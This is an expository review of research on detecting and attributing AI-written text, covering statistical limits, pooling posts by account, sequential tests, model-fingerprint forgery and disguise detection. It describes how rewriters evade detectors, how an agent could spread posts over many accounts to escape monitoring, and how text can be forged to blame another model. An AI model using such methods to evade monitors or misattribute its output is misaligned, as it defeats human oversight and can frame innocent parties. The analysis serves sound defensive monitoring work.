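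Any detector flags some set of texts, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by TV at most. If TV is 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch no more than 11% of machine texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, averaged this limit over all false positive rates to get a limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

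If the total variation distance between two distributions of text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This limit applies even to a detector with perfect knowledge of both distributions.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder because better models would imitate human writing more closely, which would reduce TV. In their tests, the output of larger GPT-2 models was closer to ordinary web text than that of smaller ones. But to make TV computable, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups, which ignores nearly everything that stylometry measures.

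For undisguised text from current chatbots, TV is large. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 4 Carbon's true positive rate was about 97 percentage points above its false positive rate, so TV between the collections tested must be at least about 0.97.

The bound matters more for disguised text, but a low catch rate doesn't prove that a disguise has brought TV close to zero. Binoculars caught almost none of the texts rewritten by StealthRL, but its AUROC was 0.055, so reversing its scores would give 0.945. By Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least 0.67. The disguised texts were still far from human writing, but Binoculars usually scored them as more human than the human texts.

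### How small differences add up

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) object that a monitor often has more than one text. For example, someone who wants to know whether a Twitter account is a bot can usually collect many of its posts. The paper concludes that detection is nearly always possible with enough samples, unless human and machine writing are exactly alike.

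Two bounds show how many samples that takes. Let TV(n) be the distance between a batch of n human texts and a batch of n machine texts, all independent. If we replace the human texts with machine texts one at a time, each replacement changes the probability of any set of batches by at most TV, so TV(n) is at most n × TV.

For the lower bound, take every possible text, multiply the probabilities that the two sources give it, and take the square root. Call the sum of all these square roots B. The overlap between the sources, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each text, equals 1 − TV. B is at least as large as the overlap, because the square root of a product is never below the smaller factor. Probabilities of independent texts multiply, so the same sum for a batch is Bⁿ, and TV(n) is at least 1 − Bⁿ. Finally, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) shows that B is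 at most √(1 − TV²), which is itself at most 1 − TV²/2. Together:

1 − (1 − TV²/2)ⁿ ≤ TV(n) ≤ n × TV

Suppose the monitor wants a TV(n) of 0.9 and TV for one text is 0.1. By the upper bound, the monitor needs at least 9 texts. By the lower bound, 460 are always enough, because 0.995⁴⁶⁰ is just under 0.1. Chakraborty and colleagues' own proof is easier to picture but requires more texts. In it, the monitor picks the set with the largest difference, such as comments with a semicolon, counts how many of the n texts belong to it, and checks whether that count is closer to the number expected from a machine or from a person. By their formula, 600 texts guarantee a TV(n) of 0.9.

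| TV for one text | Highest possible AUROC on one text | Minimum number of texts for TV(n) = 0.9 | Number that always suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 5 | 114 |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 9 | 460 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 90 | about 46,000 |

A disguise that halves TV therefore roughly quadruples the number of texts that guarantee success.

The gap between 9 and 460 is wide because TV measures the size of a difference but not its kind. If a model puts a phrase that no person would write into 10% of its texts, TV is 0.1, and the monitor has a 90% chance of seeing the phrase at least once in 22 texts. The monitor needs many more texts to detect a habit that both sources share but one shows slightly more often.

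The two sizes of Llama 3.1 that Modarres and colleagues compared are an example of the slow kind. The mathematics applies to attribution too, since the two sources can be any two writers. After the texts were paraphrased and stripped, their classifier identified the correct model 54.7% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.094 (2 × 0.547 − 1). If its errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over about 300 texts would be right 95% of the time.

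Even at a TV(n) of 0.9, the best possible detector would have an average error rate of 5%. Schnell uses student essays to show what such an error rate means when machine text is rare, and the same arithmetic applies to accounts. If machines run 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts, a detector that misclassifies 5% of machine accounts and 5% of human accounts flags 95 machine accounts and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the flagged accounts are run by machines. With a TV of 0.1, 919 texts per account would always be enough to cut the average error to 0.5%, but a third of the flagged accounts would still be human.

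### What the bounds assume

Real texts are seldom independent. An agent's comments in one thread respond to the same post and repeat the same points, so a monitor learns less from the twentieth than from the first. Chakraborty and colleagues extended their result to such cases, using a number ρ that runs from 0 for independent texts to 1 for texts whose average content follows entirely from the earlier ones. Their proof works only if the dependence, averaged over all texts, is less than half of TV, although they conclude that detection is still possible for any TV above zero. With a TV of 0.1 and long threads, ρ would have to be below about 0.05. For texts more closely related than that, the proof doesn't guarantee detection, however many texts the monitor has.

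The bounds also treat each source as fixed, but Schnell points out that neither people nor models write in one fixed way. A detector for general use has to separate every plausible kind of human writing from every plausible kind of machine writing, and a large TV between one pair is little evidence of a large TV between the others.

Finally, the bounds describe a perfect detector, which requires exact knowledge of both sources. A real monitor has only samples, so its detector may miss most of the difference. Chakraborty and colleagues tested real detectors, mostly on text from older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. In their most striking result, a simple word-count classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two.

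That is suspiciously large. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, adding a second independent text should raise an AUROC of 0.73 to only about 0.81. The researchers built their pairs from a few hundred passages, so the same passage may have appeared in both training and test pairs. Their paraphrasing test is more believable. Paraphrasing lowered a RoBERTa detector's performance by about 15%, but the detector still did better as the texts got longer.

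### Averaging a detector's scores

Rivera Soto and colleagues ran the best test with deliberately disguised text. They averaged each detector's scores over N documents and reported the result for the strongest of nine detectors at each N, again counting only false positive rates up to 1%. Choosing the strongest detector slightly favours the monitor, since a real monitor wouldn't know in advance which one that would be.

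Averaging scores across many texts helps because it shrinks chance variation but leaves a consistent difference unchanged. Suppose machine comments score a third of a standard deviation higher than human ones on average. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human comments would catch 2.3% of machine comments when judging them one at a time. The average of 50 comments varies about a seventh as much as a single score (√50 ≈ 7.1), so the same difference equals 2.4 standard deviations of that average. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human batches would then catch 51% of machine batches.

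In the experiment, all nine detectors were nearly perfect on undisguised text when given a handful of documents. Five documents were enough to identify text from the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, mainly with StyleDetect, while Fast-DetectGPT and similar detectors still had trouble. Pooling documents can't help a detector when the disguise has removed the difference it measures. If the disguised texts score as more human than real human texts, averaging the scores strengthens the wrong conclusion.

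The rewriter that imitates real people, which evaded all nine detectors on single texts, took many more documents to detect. On Reddit it evaded detection until about 50 documents were examined together, and it also did well on Amazon reviews, but five blog excerpts were enough to expose it. Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute the difference to its training on informal Reddit comments, which resemble reviews more than they resemble blogs. A model trying to hide may therefore be exposed by far fewer documents in an unfamiliar setting than its success elsewhere suggests.

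Varying the style didn't prevent detection either. The rewriter apparently imitated a different, randomly chosen person for each text, but the imitations must have had enough in common to be identified when examined together.

These numbers may not apply to real accounts. Each test set has only one text per human author, so a batch of 50 human comments apparently came from 50 people. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can distinguish a group of imitated people from a group of real ones. A real account usually has one writer with stable habits, and averaging more of that person's texts doesn't bring the score any closer to the general human average.

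The effect could be large. In the example above, if people's long-run averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, in the same units as the difference of a third, and machine accounts vary equally because each imitates a different person, the detector would catch only about a quarter of machine accounts at a 1% false positive rate, even with unlimited texts from each. Repeating the experiment with 50 comments per person would show how much this matters.

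### Deciding while the texts arrive

A monitor who follows an account over time also has to decide when there is enough evidence to flag it. Flagging the account as soon as one post tests positive would falsely accuse too many people. With a 1% false positive rate per post, a person who writes 100 posts has a 63% chance of being falsely accused (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and in the long run nearly everyone would be accused.

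Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, offer a better rule. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar. Each time the account posts, the program compares the post's detector score with that of a randomly chosen human text, and the gambler wins or loses money depending on which is higher. The program sets the direction and size of each bet beforehand, based on earlier results. If the account's scores have the same average as the human texts, the bets are fair, and a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning one dollar into 100. A monitor who flags the account when the gambler reaches $100 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 1% for the account's whole history. If the scores differ and the gambler's money grows by 5% per post, the monitor flags the account after about 95 posts.

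Since the gambler can bet in either direction, the test also catches disguised texts that score as too human on a detector, as StealthRL's did on Binoculars. But the 1% guarantee covers only people whose average score matches that of the human samples. Anyone whose natural style scores differently is more likely to be falsely flagged the more they write, and eventually will be.

The problem is realistic. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors are outdated, and another study Schnell cites found that detectors built for one standardized exam did not disadvantage non-native speakers. But an error caused by a writer's normal style recurs in every text, so pooling the texts will make the false result look more certain. A monitor should take its human samples from comparable writers,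 or ideally from the account holder's own earlier texts, if it can be sure that a person wrote them.

### Which texts belong together?

Pooling texts works only if the monitor knows which ones share a source, and a hider can make this difficult. An agent that spreads 460 posts over 50 accounts leaves about nine on each. To regroup the posts, the monitor could compare accounts in pairs, but 1,000 accounts make 499,500 pairs. If the comparison wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs, it produces nearly 5,000 false links. The comparison also relies on the fingerprint that the disguise was meant to remove.

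A frontier model can sometimes link a text to an account without comparing it to other texts. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. But the model must have seen the person's writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that had no earlier activity in the same forum. The method therefore threatens the anonymity of people who have posted for years much more than that of an agent with a new account.

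A monitor that only wants to know which model wrote the texts can pool them across agents and accounts. The roughly 18,000 posts on the small German wiki came from many agents, but an investigator with good reason to think they all ran on the same model could treat the posts as one large sample. The risk is that a few hundred posts by another model, or by people, end up in the sample unnoticed.

A platform that has already grouped texts by account usually has other evidence too. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) reports tests on 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier that used only each account's history did about as well as one that also used 12 features from the profile description and a sampled post. Because it never reads the posts, it did equally well after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to match human statistics. The text features came from a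 single post, so the study doesn't show what pooling many posts would have added. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that looks for accounts run by language models, using text, profile settings and the order in which an account posts and replies. Automated accounts tend to repeat the same sequences, so a file-compression program can shrink records of their activity more than those of human accounts.

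Such evidence can show that an account is automated, but it rarely shows which model wrote its posts. The monitor still needs the text to identify the model.

### Accounts that mix human and machine writing

A person may write some of an account's posts and leave the rest to a model. If the monitor can't tell which are which, the account's writing as a whole is closer to a human's than the model's writing is. When the model writes a share q of the posts, the account's TV is q × the model's TV. If the model's TV is 0.1 and it writes one post in ten, the account's TV is 0.01, and the number of posts that is always enough rises from 460 to about 46,000. A hider could lower the account's TV on purpose by taking over an account with a long human history or by copying in text that people wrote.

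Many people post a mix of AI-written and human-written text from one account without meaning to hide anything. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, written between June 2025 and February 2026. The researchers used an open detector, EditLens, to estimate how heavily AI had shaped each post, and tracked how each author's use of AI varied between posts. On such a platform, an account's average score mostly reflects how often its owner uses AI, so a high average doesn't indicate that an autonomous agent runs the account.

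There may be little text to pool. The same dataset contains an average of 2.4 posts per author over nine months. The researchers left out posts of fewer than 50 words because they are too short for the detector. Many authors will therefore have written more than the dataset contains, but most accounts of this kind would still have far fewer than 50 usable documents.

A monitor is more likely to detect machine posts if they come in one block. If a person ran an account until March and an agent has run it since, the monitor can split the posts at that point and examine each part separately. It can't do this when human and machine posts are mixed at random.

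### Who already holds enough texts

Rivera Soto and colleagues anticipate the objection that a hider can collect any number of samples from the person it imitates, while the monitor sees only what the hider chooses to publish. They reply that in many settings where detection matters, the monitor already has several texts from each author. Schools keep students' essays and discussion posts, conference organizers can pool each reviewer's reviews, and platforms keep users' full histories. They aim to describe when detection is reliable, and they don't claim that those conditions hold everywhere.

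The reply is convincing for platforms with busy accounts but weaker for schools and journals. A teacher may have five or ten essays by a student, which would have been enough to expose the text tuned against Fast-DetectGPT, but not the imitating rewriter on Reddit. A conference may have only three or four reviews from a reviewer. Older texts help only if the writer's use of AI has stayed the same, and a student who started using a chatbot last month will have written most of the earlier essays without it. Still, Rivera Soto and colleagues have a good argument for requiring several texts before accusing a student, because a single odd essay is a poor basis for a misconduct case.

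A monitor who has too few texts can sometimes ask for more. Schnell contrasts a detector, which has only a finished text, with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can question an unseen human or machine and choose each question based on the last answer. In the bounds, the interrogator increases n and can also increase TV by choosing questions that people and machines answer differently. A platform could question an account that replies to messages, but the Philadelphia police could not have questioned the source of an anonymous tip this way.

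## Can one model's text be made to look like another's?

A forger who wants OpenAI to be blamed for a message Claude wrote must get the monitor to name OpenAI, while naming any source other than Claude is enough if the goal is only to hide that Claude wrote it.

Forgery is harder than escape because fewer outcomes count as success. If the monitor chooses among four models, three of the labels would be an escape from the true source, but only one would be a successful forgery. Almost any thorough rewrite removes some of a writer's habits, but a forger also has to add another writer's habits and use them as that writer does. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes a murder case in which a forger failed to do this. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife, Debbie, and emailed her family and friends in her name for almost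 three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists could tell that he used them for different grammatical functions than she did.

Forgery also harms monitoring more than chance errors do. When several texts from one account are misattributed by chance, their labels may differ, which is a warning sign. Forged texts mostly get the same wrong label, so collecting more of them can make that label look better supported.

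### Forging a model's fingerprint

*Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested forgery on summaries, because different models' summaries of the same document differ mainly in style. Four small commercial models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini) summarized news articles, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. The researchers trained four types of classifier to identify which model wrote each summary. On unaltered summaries, the classifiers were right 85.9% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

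The forger trained a rewriter using its own labelled samples from the four models and a stand-in classifier. It never queried the classifiers that later judged the results, and it didn't have their training texts. The table shows how often those classifiers mislabelled a text and how often they gave it the label the forger had chosen. The last column shows how often a text would have got the chosen label if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong labels.

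| Text | Escaped the true label | Got the chosen label | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 14.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Paraphrased with no target | 61.3% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
| Best earlier rewriter | 75.2% | 33.1% | 25.1% |
| New rewriter | 85.7% | 60.8% | 28.6% |

With the best earlier rewriter, text avoided being attributed to the original model three times in four, but it was attributed to the target model only eight percentage points more often than chance. With the new rewriter, that margin was 32 points. Measuring only how often the original model was identified would have made the two rewriters look much more similar than they are.

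Success depended heavily on the model being imitated and the material. The rewriter passed texts off as Claude's 39.7% of the time, compared with 64.1% to 70.3% for the other three models. Its success rate for imitating Claude was about 70% on news and 5% on scientific papers. Disguising Claude's text was much easier than imitating it. On the scientific papers, one classifier rejected 579 of 600 attempts to imitate Claude, but only 147 of 600 attempts to disguise Claude's summaries as another model's.

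Across all targets, success ranged from 47.2% on scientific papers to 70.2% on news. Yuan and colleagues used news summaries to work out how to imitate each model, then applied what they learned to the other material, so a forger who prepared for scientific papers might do better on them.

Many of the forgeries were poor summaries. A separate language model compared a sample of the news rewrites with the original articles and found that 37% had no serious unsupported claims. A larger, slower rewriter that the researchers had used as a teacher scored 75%, but its text passed as the target model's less often (50.7% on average across all the material). The summaries that passed the check fooled the classifiers as often as the rest, so poor quality doesn't explain the forgeries' success, and a careful forger could discard the bad ones. No human read the rewrites, and nobody has checked the judging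 model against human ratings.

### Giving the classifier more names to choose from

A classifier must pick one of its labels, so Yuan and colleagues added a fifth label and had the classifiers judge the same news forgeries again. Adding "human" made no difference, but adding the open model Gemma lowered the forger's success rate from 70.2% to 41.4%, and adding Qwen instead lowered it to 48.0%. The rewriter was a Gemma model, but that can't fully explain the drops, because the classifiers also labeled many forgeries as Qwen instead of the forger's target. The forgeries apparently shared something with the writing of small open models in general.

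Further training overcame this defence. The success rate of a second rewriter, built on Qwen, fell from 61% to 19% when the classifiers gained a Gemma label, but rose to 69% on the same test after further training that included summaries by Gemma. After similar training, the first rewriter led the classifiers to attribute Gemma's summaries to a chosen commercial model 68.3% of the time, even with "Gemma" among the possible labels. A dishonest reseller could use such a tool to charge for an expensive model while running a free one, though Yuan and colleagues have no evidence that anyone does.

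The study did not retrain the classifiers on forged texts, although Armstrong's results on blind disguises suggest that retraining could help a great deal. It also tested only summaries and only four candidate models, all of them small. It leaves open whether a frontier model such as Claude Fable 5.2, which can name the laboratory behind a text without being given a list of candidates, would misattribute the same forgeries.

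### Imitating a person

Researchers who study human authors usually test whether two texts are similar enough to share an author, which is stricter than finding the candidate a text most resembles. This is called authorship verification. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used small language models that anyone can download to attack a verifier. To test concealment, they took pairs of texts that the verifier had correctly matched to the same person and used the models to rewrite one text in each pair. The rewriting changed the verifier's answer in up to 92% of cases with celebrities' tweets and up to 83% with fan fiction.

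Impersonation, which Alperin and colleagues consider much harder, succeeded at most 78% of the time. They tested it only on fan fiction, so this figure should be compared with 83%, not 92%. The maximum also makes impersonation look easier than it was, since two language models averaged 50% and 55%, and an older technique succeeded 11% of the time for one target author and 77% for another. The imitations could also change the text considerably. In one printed example, a calm third-person passage became a first-person one with swearing.

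Other verification methods have been much better at detecting impersonation. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, using four kinds of instructions that ranged from a single sentence to elaborate planning. The six verification methods they tested rejected most of the imitations, and no kind of instruction consistently produced better imitations than the others. Two of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because the imitations had a more varied vocabulary, while real people repeat their favourite phrases.

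Newer models also did badly. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models from late 2025 imitate the reviews of 100 Amazon customers. They gave each model three of a customer's reviews and asked for a new one in the same style. A verifier accepted 32.5% of the imitations by Gemini 3 Pro and between 0% and 2.5% of those by each of the other five.

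Gemini's success came largely from copying. Under each of two sets of instructions, one of which forbade copying, it reused about 700 sentences word for word. The customers' reviews shared only 58 sentences with each other. An investigator who has the customer's published reviews could find such copying with a simple text search.

The imitations could also usually be traced to the model that wrote them. Gupta and Ishihara trained simple classifiers to sort the reviews into seven groups, one for each model and one for the real customers, and the classifiers were right about 87% of the time. Most of the models had kept their own style and failed to pick up the customer's.

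This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that imitating a real author helped models get past commercial detectors, because those detectors only check whether a human wrote the text. A text can look human-written without looking like the work of one particular person.

The higher success rate for forging models, 60.8%, isn't directly comparable either. Yuan and colleagues' rewriter was specially trained, while Gupta and Ishihara used plain instructions. A forgery also passes a four-way classifier if it is closer to the target than to the three alternatives, whereas it passes a verifier only if it is close enough to the target. Models may also be easier to imitate than people. Gupta and Ishihara found that consistent writers were easier to imitate, and a model's summaries are probably more uniform than a person's reviews. Forgers can also get as many samples from a commercial model as they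 are willing to pay for.

A monitor could therefore check whether a text is close enough to Claude's known writing, instead of which of four models it most resembles. That would probably stop some forgeries but not all, since even Armstrong's detector, which can abstain, often attributed text to the wrong source after the register changed.

### When a disguise frames someone

A hider may put the blame on someone else without intending to. Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, call this misattribution harm. If the text is a threatening message and the classifier has to name someone from a list, every successful escape points to an innocent person. They argue that a good disguise should therefore leave the classifier unsure, and they measure this by the entropy of the probabilities that it gives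 to the *n* candidates:

uncertainty = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

The result is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one candidate and 1 if it assigns the same probability to every candidate. Suppose it assigns a disguised text probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three people, and the person with 0.7 is innocent. The uncertainty is 0.73. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the classifier would still rank the innocent person first, but the uncertainty would be 0.99, so a careful investigator would not accuse anyone.

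Altakrori and colleagues compared four disguises. On texts by five authors, translating the text through other languages and back raised the average uncertainty from 0.74 to 0.82, probably because it produced a generic style. Mutant-X, which stops only when a classifier attributes the text to someone else, lowered it slightly, to 0.73. A generic style is therefore a better disguise than an imitation for a writer who doesn't want someone else blamed.

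The measure has two weaknesses. The average apparently includes texts that the classifier still attributed correctly, and more uncertainty about those texts protects the real author rather than an innocent one. The classifier's probabilities also greatly understated its reliability, since it was right about 96.4% of the original texts despite an uncertainty of 0.74.

Deliberate forgery can make a classifier confidently wrong. In at least 70% of the successful news forgeries by Yuan and colleagues' rewriter, one classifier gave the imitated model a probability above 99%. A monitor who accepted only confident verdicts would still have attributed most of these forgeries to the wrong model.

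### What a label is worth as evidence

Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. In authorship cases, according to *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), the ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the candidate wrote the text with how probable it is if someone else did. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither side. The scores from verification methods aren't likelihood ratios until experts calibrate them on texts of known origin.

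Suppose a four-way classifier is 85.9% accurate for every model and its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong labels. It then gives the label "Claude" to 85.9% of Claude's texts and 4.7% of the other models' texts (14.1% ÷ 3). A text by Claude is therefore about 18 times as likely to get this label as a text by another model (a likelihood ratio of 85.9 ÷ 4.7).

If forgers try to disguise a tenth of the other models' texts as Claude's and succeed 60.8% of the time, the share of those models' texts labeled "Claude" rises to 0.9 × 4.7% + 0.1 × 60.8% = 10.3%. The ratio then falls to 85.9 ÷ 10.3, or about 8 to 1.

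The ratio doesn't give the probability that Claude wrote the text, because that also depends on what the monitor knew beforehand. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) gives the rule that connects them:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If all four models were equally likely at first, the odds on Claude were 1 to 3. A ratio of 18 raises them to about 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. The result for other shares of forged text is:

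| Share of other models' texts forged to look like Claude's | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Claude wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 86% |
| 1% | 16.3 | 84% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 47% |
| All | 1.4 | 32% |

A monitor can measure a classifier's error rate in advance, but nobody knows how common forgery is. The share of forged texts also varies by case, and may be close to zero for ordinary spam, because a spammer has no reason to blame a particular laboratory. If a text would badly embarrass one company and its competitor's agents are among the suspects, the last row may be closer to the truth, in which case the monitor learns almost nothing from the label.

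The average success rate can also be misleading. On scientific papers, the classifiers were 96.6% accurate and only about 5% of attempts to imitate Claude succeeded. The same calculation gives a ratio of 84 without forgery and 63 if a tenth of the other texts are forgeries. On news, it gives 19 and 8. These figures assume that the classifiers recognize all four models equally well, but they show why a monitor should use rates measured on the kind of text it is checking and for the model being imitated.

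Forgery also makes the usual way of combining evidence overstate its strength. Two independent "Claude" labels would favour Claude by 18 × 18, or more than 300 to 1. If a forger produced both texts, the correct ratio would be about 2 to 1 (1.4 × 1.4).

With many texts, counting the labels works better than multiplying ratios. The classifier should label about 86 of 100 real Claude texts "Claude", compared with about 61 of 100 forgeries. If the texts are independent, that gap is far larger than chance would produce. But a forger could narrow it by checking each text with a stand-in classifier and discarding those not labeled "Claude".

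### A lead or proof of origin

Forensic guidance separates the strength of evidence from the question of who did it. Under European guidelines described in a presentation published by NIST, the US standards institute, an expert should assess the value of the findings without giving an opinion on which side is right. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* suggests wording such as "50 times more support" for one explanation than for another. In the example, an expert could say that the label gives 18 times more support to Claude than to the other three models, but the statement would be misleading without the condition that nobody forged the text.

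Even with the condition, 18 to 1 makes Claude 95% likely to be the author only if it was 50% likely beforehand. If Claude was expected to have written one in twenty such texts, the probability after the label would be 49%, or 30% if a tenth of the other models' texts were forgeries.

A ratio of 8 to 1 can help an investigator choose where to look first. It can justify asking the named laboratory to search its records, since the main harm if the lead is wrong is a wasted search. It isn't enough to accuse the laboratory publicly or penalize a customer, because even without forgery, the text could come from a model outside the list, including one that learned its style from Claude's outputs. Proof of origin needs evidence that a rewriter can't change, such as the provider's logs or a signed record.

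A style test is even less useful for clearing a model. For undisguised text, a label other than "Claude" is evidence against Claude's authorship by about 7 to 1, because 95.3% of the other models' texts get such a label, compared with 14.1% of Claude's. But if Claude's user ran the text through Yuan and colleagues' rewriter, it would get such a label about 85.7% of the time, and the ratio would drop to 1.1 to 1. Anthropic therefore could not clear Claude of writing a suspicious message by showing that a classifier had attributed it to GPT.

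## Does disguise leave traces of its own?

A monitor can sometimes tell that someone altered a text to hide its source, even if the monitor can no longer identify the source. Signs of alteration may be a reason to look further, for example by checking an account's records or switching to a classifier trained on disguised samples. That reason is weaker if many honest writers produce text with the same signs.

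### When people hide their own style

Researchers first studied this question with human writers. In 2012, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt published an experiment with 45 people recruited online. Each person supplied at least 6,500 words of their earlier formal writing, then wrote two essays of about 500 words. They described their neighborhood while trying, without advice, to hide their usual style, and described a day in their life while imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. On these essays, the accuracy of a classifier trained on their earlier writing fell to about chance or below.

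*Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (Wang, Juola and Riddell, 2026) reanalysed the original essays and found the same large drop in accuracy. But the original study had no control group. It compared the classifier's accuracy on the disguised essays with its accuracy on the participants' earlier samples, which was 82% with 40 candidates. One person's samples often share a subject, so the classifier could use topic as well as style. It would have lost those topic cues on any new essay, disguised or not.

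They had therefore repeated the experiment in 2019 with new participants. Everyone described their neighborhood, and random assignment decided who hid their style, who imitated McCarthy and who got no instruction. The researchers also ran the undisguised essays through machine translation and back. With ten candidates, guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Disguise | Right author named |
|---|---|
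| None | 36.6% |
| Translation through German and Japanese | 28.9% |
| Translation through German | 26.5% |
| Translation through Japanese | 23.6% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% |
| Hiding one's own style | 14.0% |

Both human strategies still made authors harder to identify, so the main finding held. The effect differed in size because the classifier was also wrong about most of the undisguised essays. Imitation had been the better disguise in the original data, but hiding one's style worked better in the new data. The new task was to describe a neighborhood for a college application, and McCarthy's style may suit that less than an account of someone's day. The reversal may also be partly chance, since each group had only 17 to 27 writers.

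Translation left some traces, including certain misspellings that it copied unchanged. One participant's "optomistic" was still spelled that way after translation into German and back. Wang, Juola and Riddell also cite studies in which researchers could guess the translation software and the intermediate language from the output.

In another 2012 paper, Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt tried to detect the disguise itself. Their idea, according to *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020), was that people follow a particular style when they try to hide their own. The detector counted features such as capital letters, long words, digits and function words (like "of" and "the"), and learned which combinations were typical of disguised text. It worked on texts that people had disguised by hand.

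### Tools that make prose less smooth

Mahmood and colleagues tested three tools to find out whether automatic disguises were as easy to recognise. One simplified sentences and replaced words with synonyms, another moved features such as punctuation and sentence length towards the average of a collection, and the third, Mutant-X, searched for the word changes that interfered most with an attribution classifier. All three start with human writing and keep much of it, so their output mixes traces of the tool with the writer's own style.

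Their detector measured smoothness, meaning how well each word fits its context. A language model (BERT or GPT-2) estimated each word's probability, and the most reliable version of the detector sorted these probabilities from highest to lowest and plotted them as a curve. The awkward synonyms in a disguised text are improbable words, so its curve falls more steeply. A classifier then learned to tell the curves of disguised texts from those of originals.

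Mahmood and colleagues reported the results as F1 scores. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are really disguised, and recall is the share of disguised texts that the detector flags, which is the same as the true positive rate. F1 combines the two so that a low value of either lowers the score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best detector had an F1 score of 0.92 on academic essays (precision 1.00, recall 0.85) and 0.77 on blog posts (precision 0.85, recall 0.71). When the researchers counted only disguises that had misled an attribution classifier, the best F1 scores were higher, at 0.95 on essays and 0.83 on blog posts. The 2012 method, designed for disguises by people, scored between 0.49 and 0.71 on the same texts.

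Disguises that worked were somewhat easier to spot, probably because they had changed more of the text. Detection also depended on the tool, as the detectors' average error rate was 7% for the simplifier and 72% for Mutant-X, which disturbed the prose least.

The average of 0.87 somewhat overstates how well disguise can be detected. Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 combinations of language model, features and classifier, and reported the best one for each collection, while about half of the combinations averaged 0.72 or less. F1 also depends on the share of texts that are disguised, which was more than a tenth in the tests. On blog posts, the figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged 1.8% of the originals. With the same error rates, its precision would fall from 85% to 28% if only one post in a hundred were disguised.

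### What a monitor gains by recognising a disguise

A monitor who recognises a disguise may be able to undo part of it. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, trained classifiers to identify which of 15 bloggers had written a post, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. They disguised posts with the simplifier or with Mutant-X and varied what the classifier had learned from:

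| Training texts | Original posts | Simplified posts | Posts changed by Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Changed by Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both disguises | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Originals and both disguises | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

If the monitor knows only that a post is disguised, it can use the classifier trained on both disguises, which raises average accuracy from 47.5% to 66.4% and recovers about two-thirds of the loss. If it also knows which tool disguised the post, accuracy is higher still, and for Mutant-X it is almost as high as on undisguised posts.

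However, a wrong guess about the tool can reduce accuracy. The classifier trained on Mutant-X's output was right about 48.5% of the simplified posts, slightly less often than the classifier that had never seen a disguise. Treating original posts as disguised lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 68.3%. Zhai and colleagues assumed that a monitor could identify the tool and did not build a detector to do so.

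Those tools followed fixed rules or replaced single words, but Armstrong's retraining results suggest that the benefit extends to rewrites by language models.

### Once language models do the rewriting

Older rewriting tools were easy to spot because they chose words that didn't fit. Language models seldom do that, but their rewrites may be too predictable, which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT are designed to detect.

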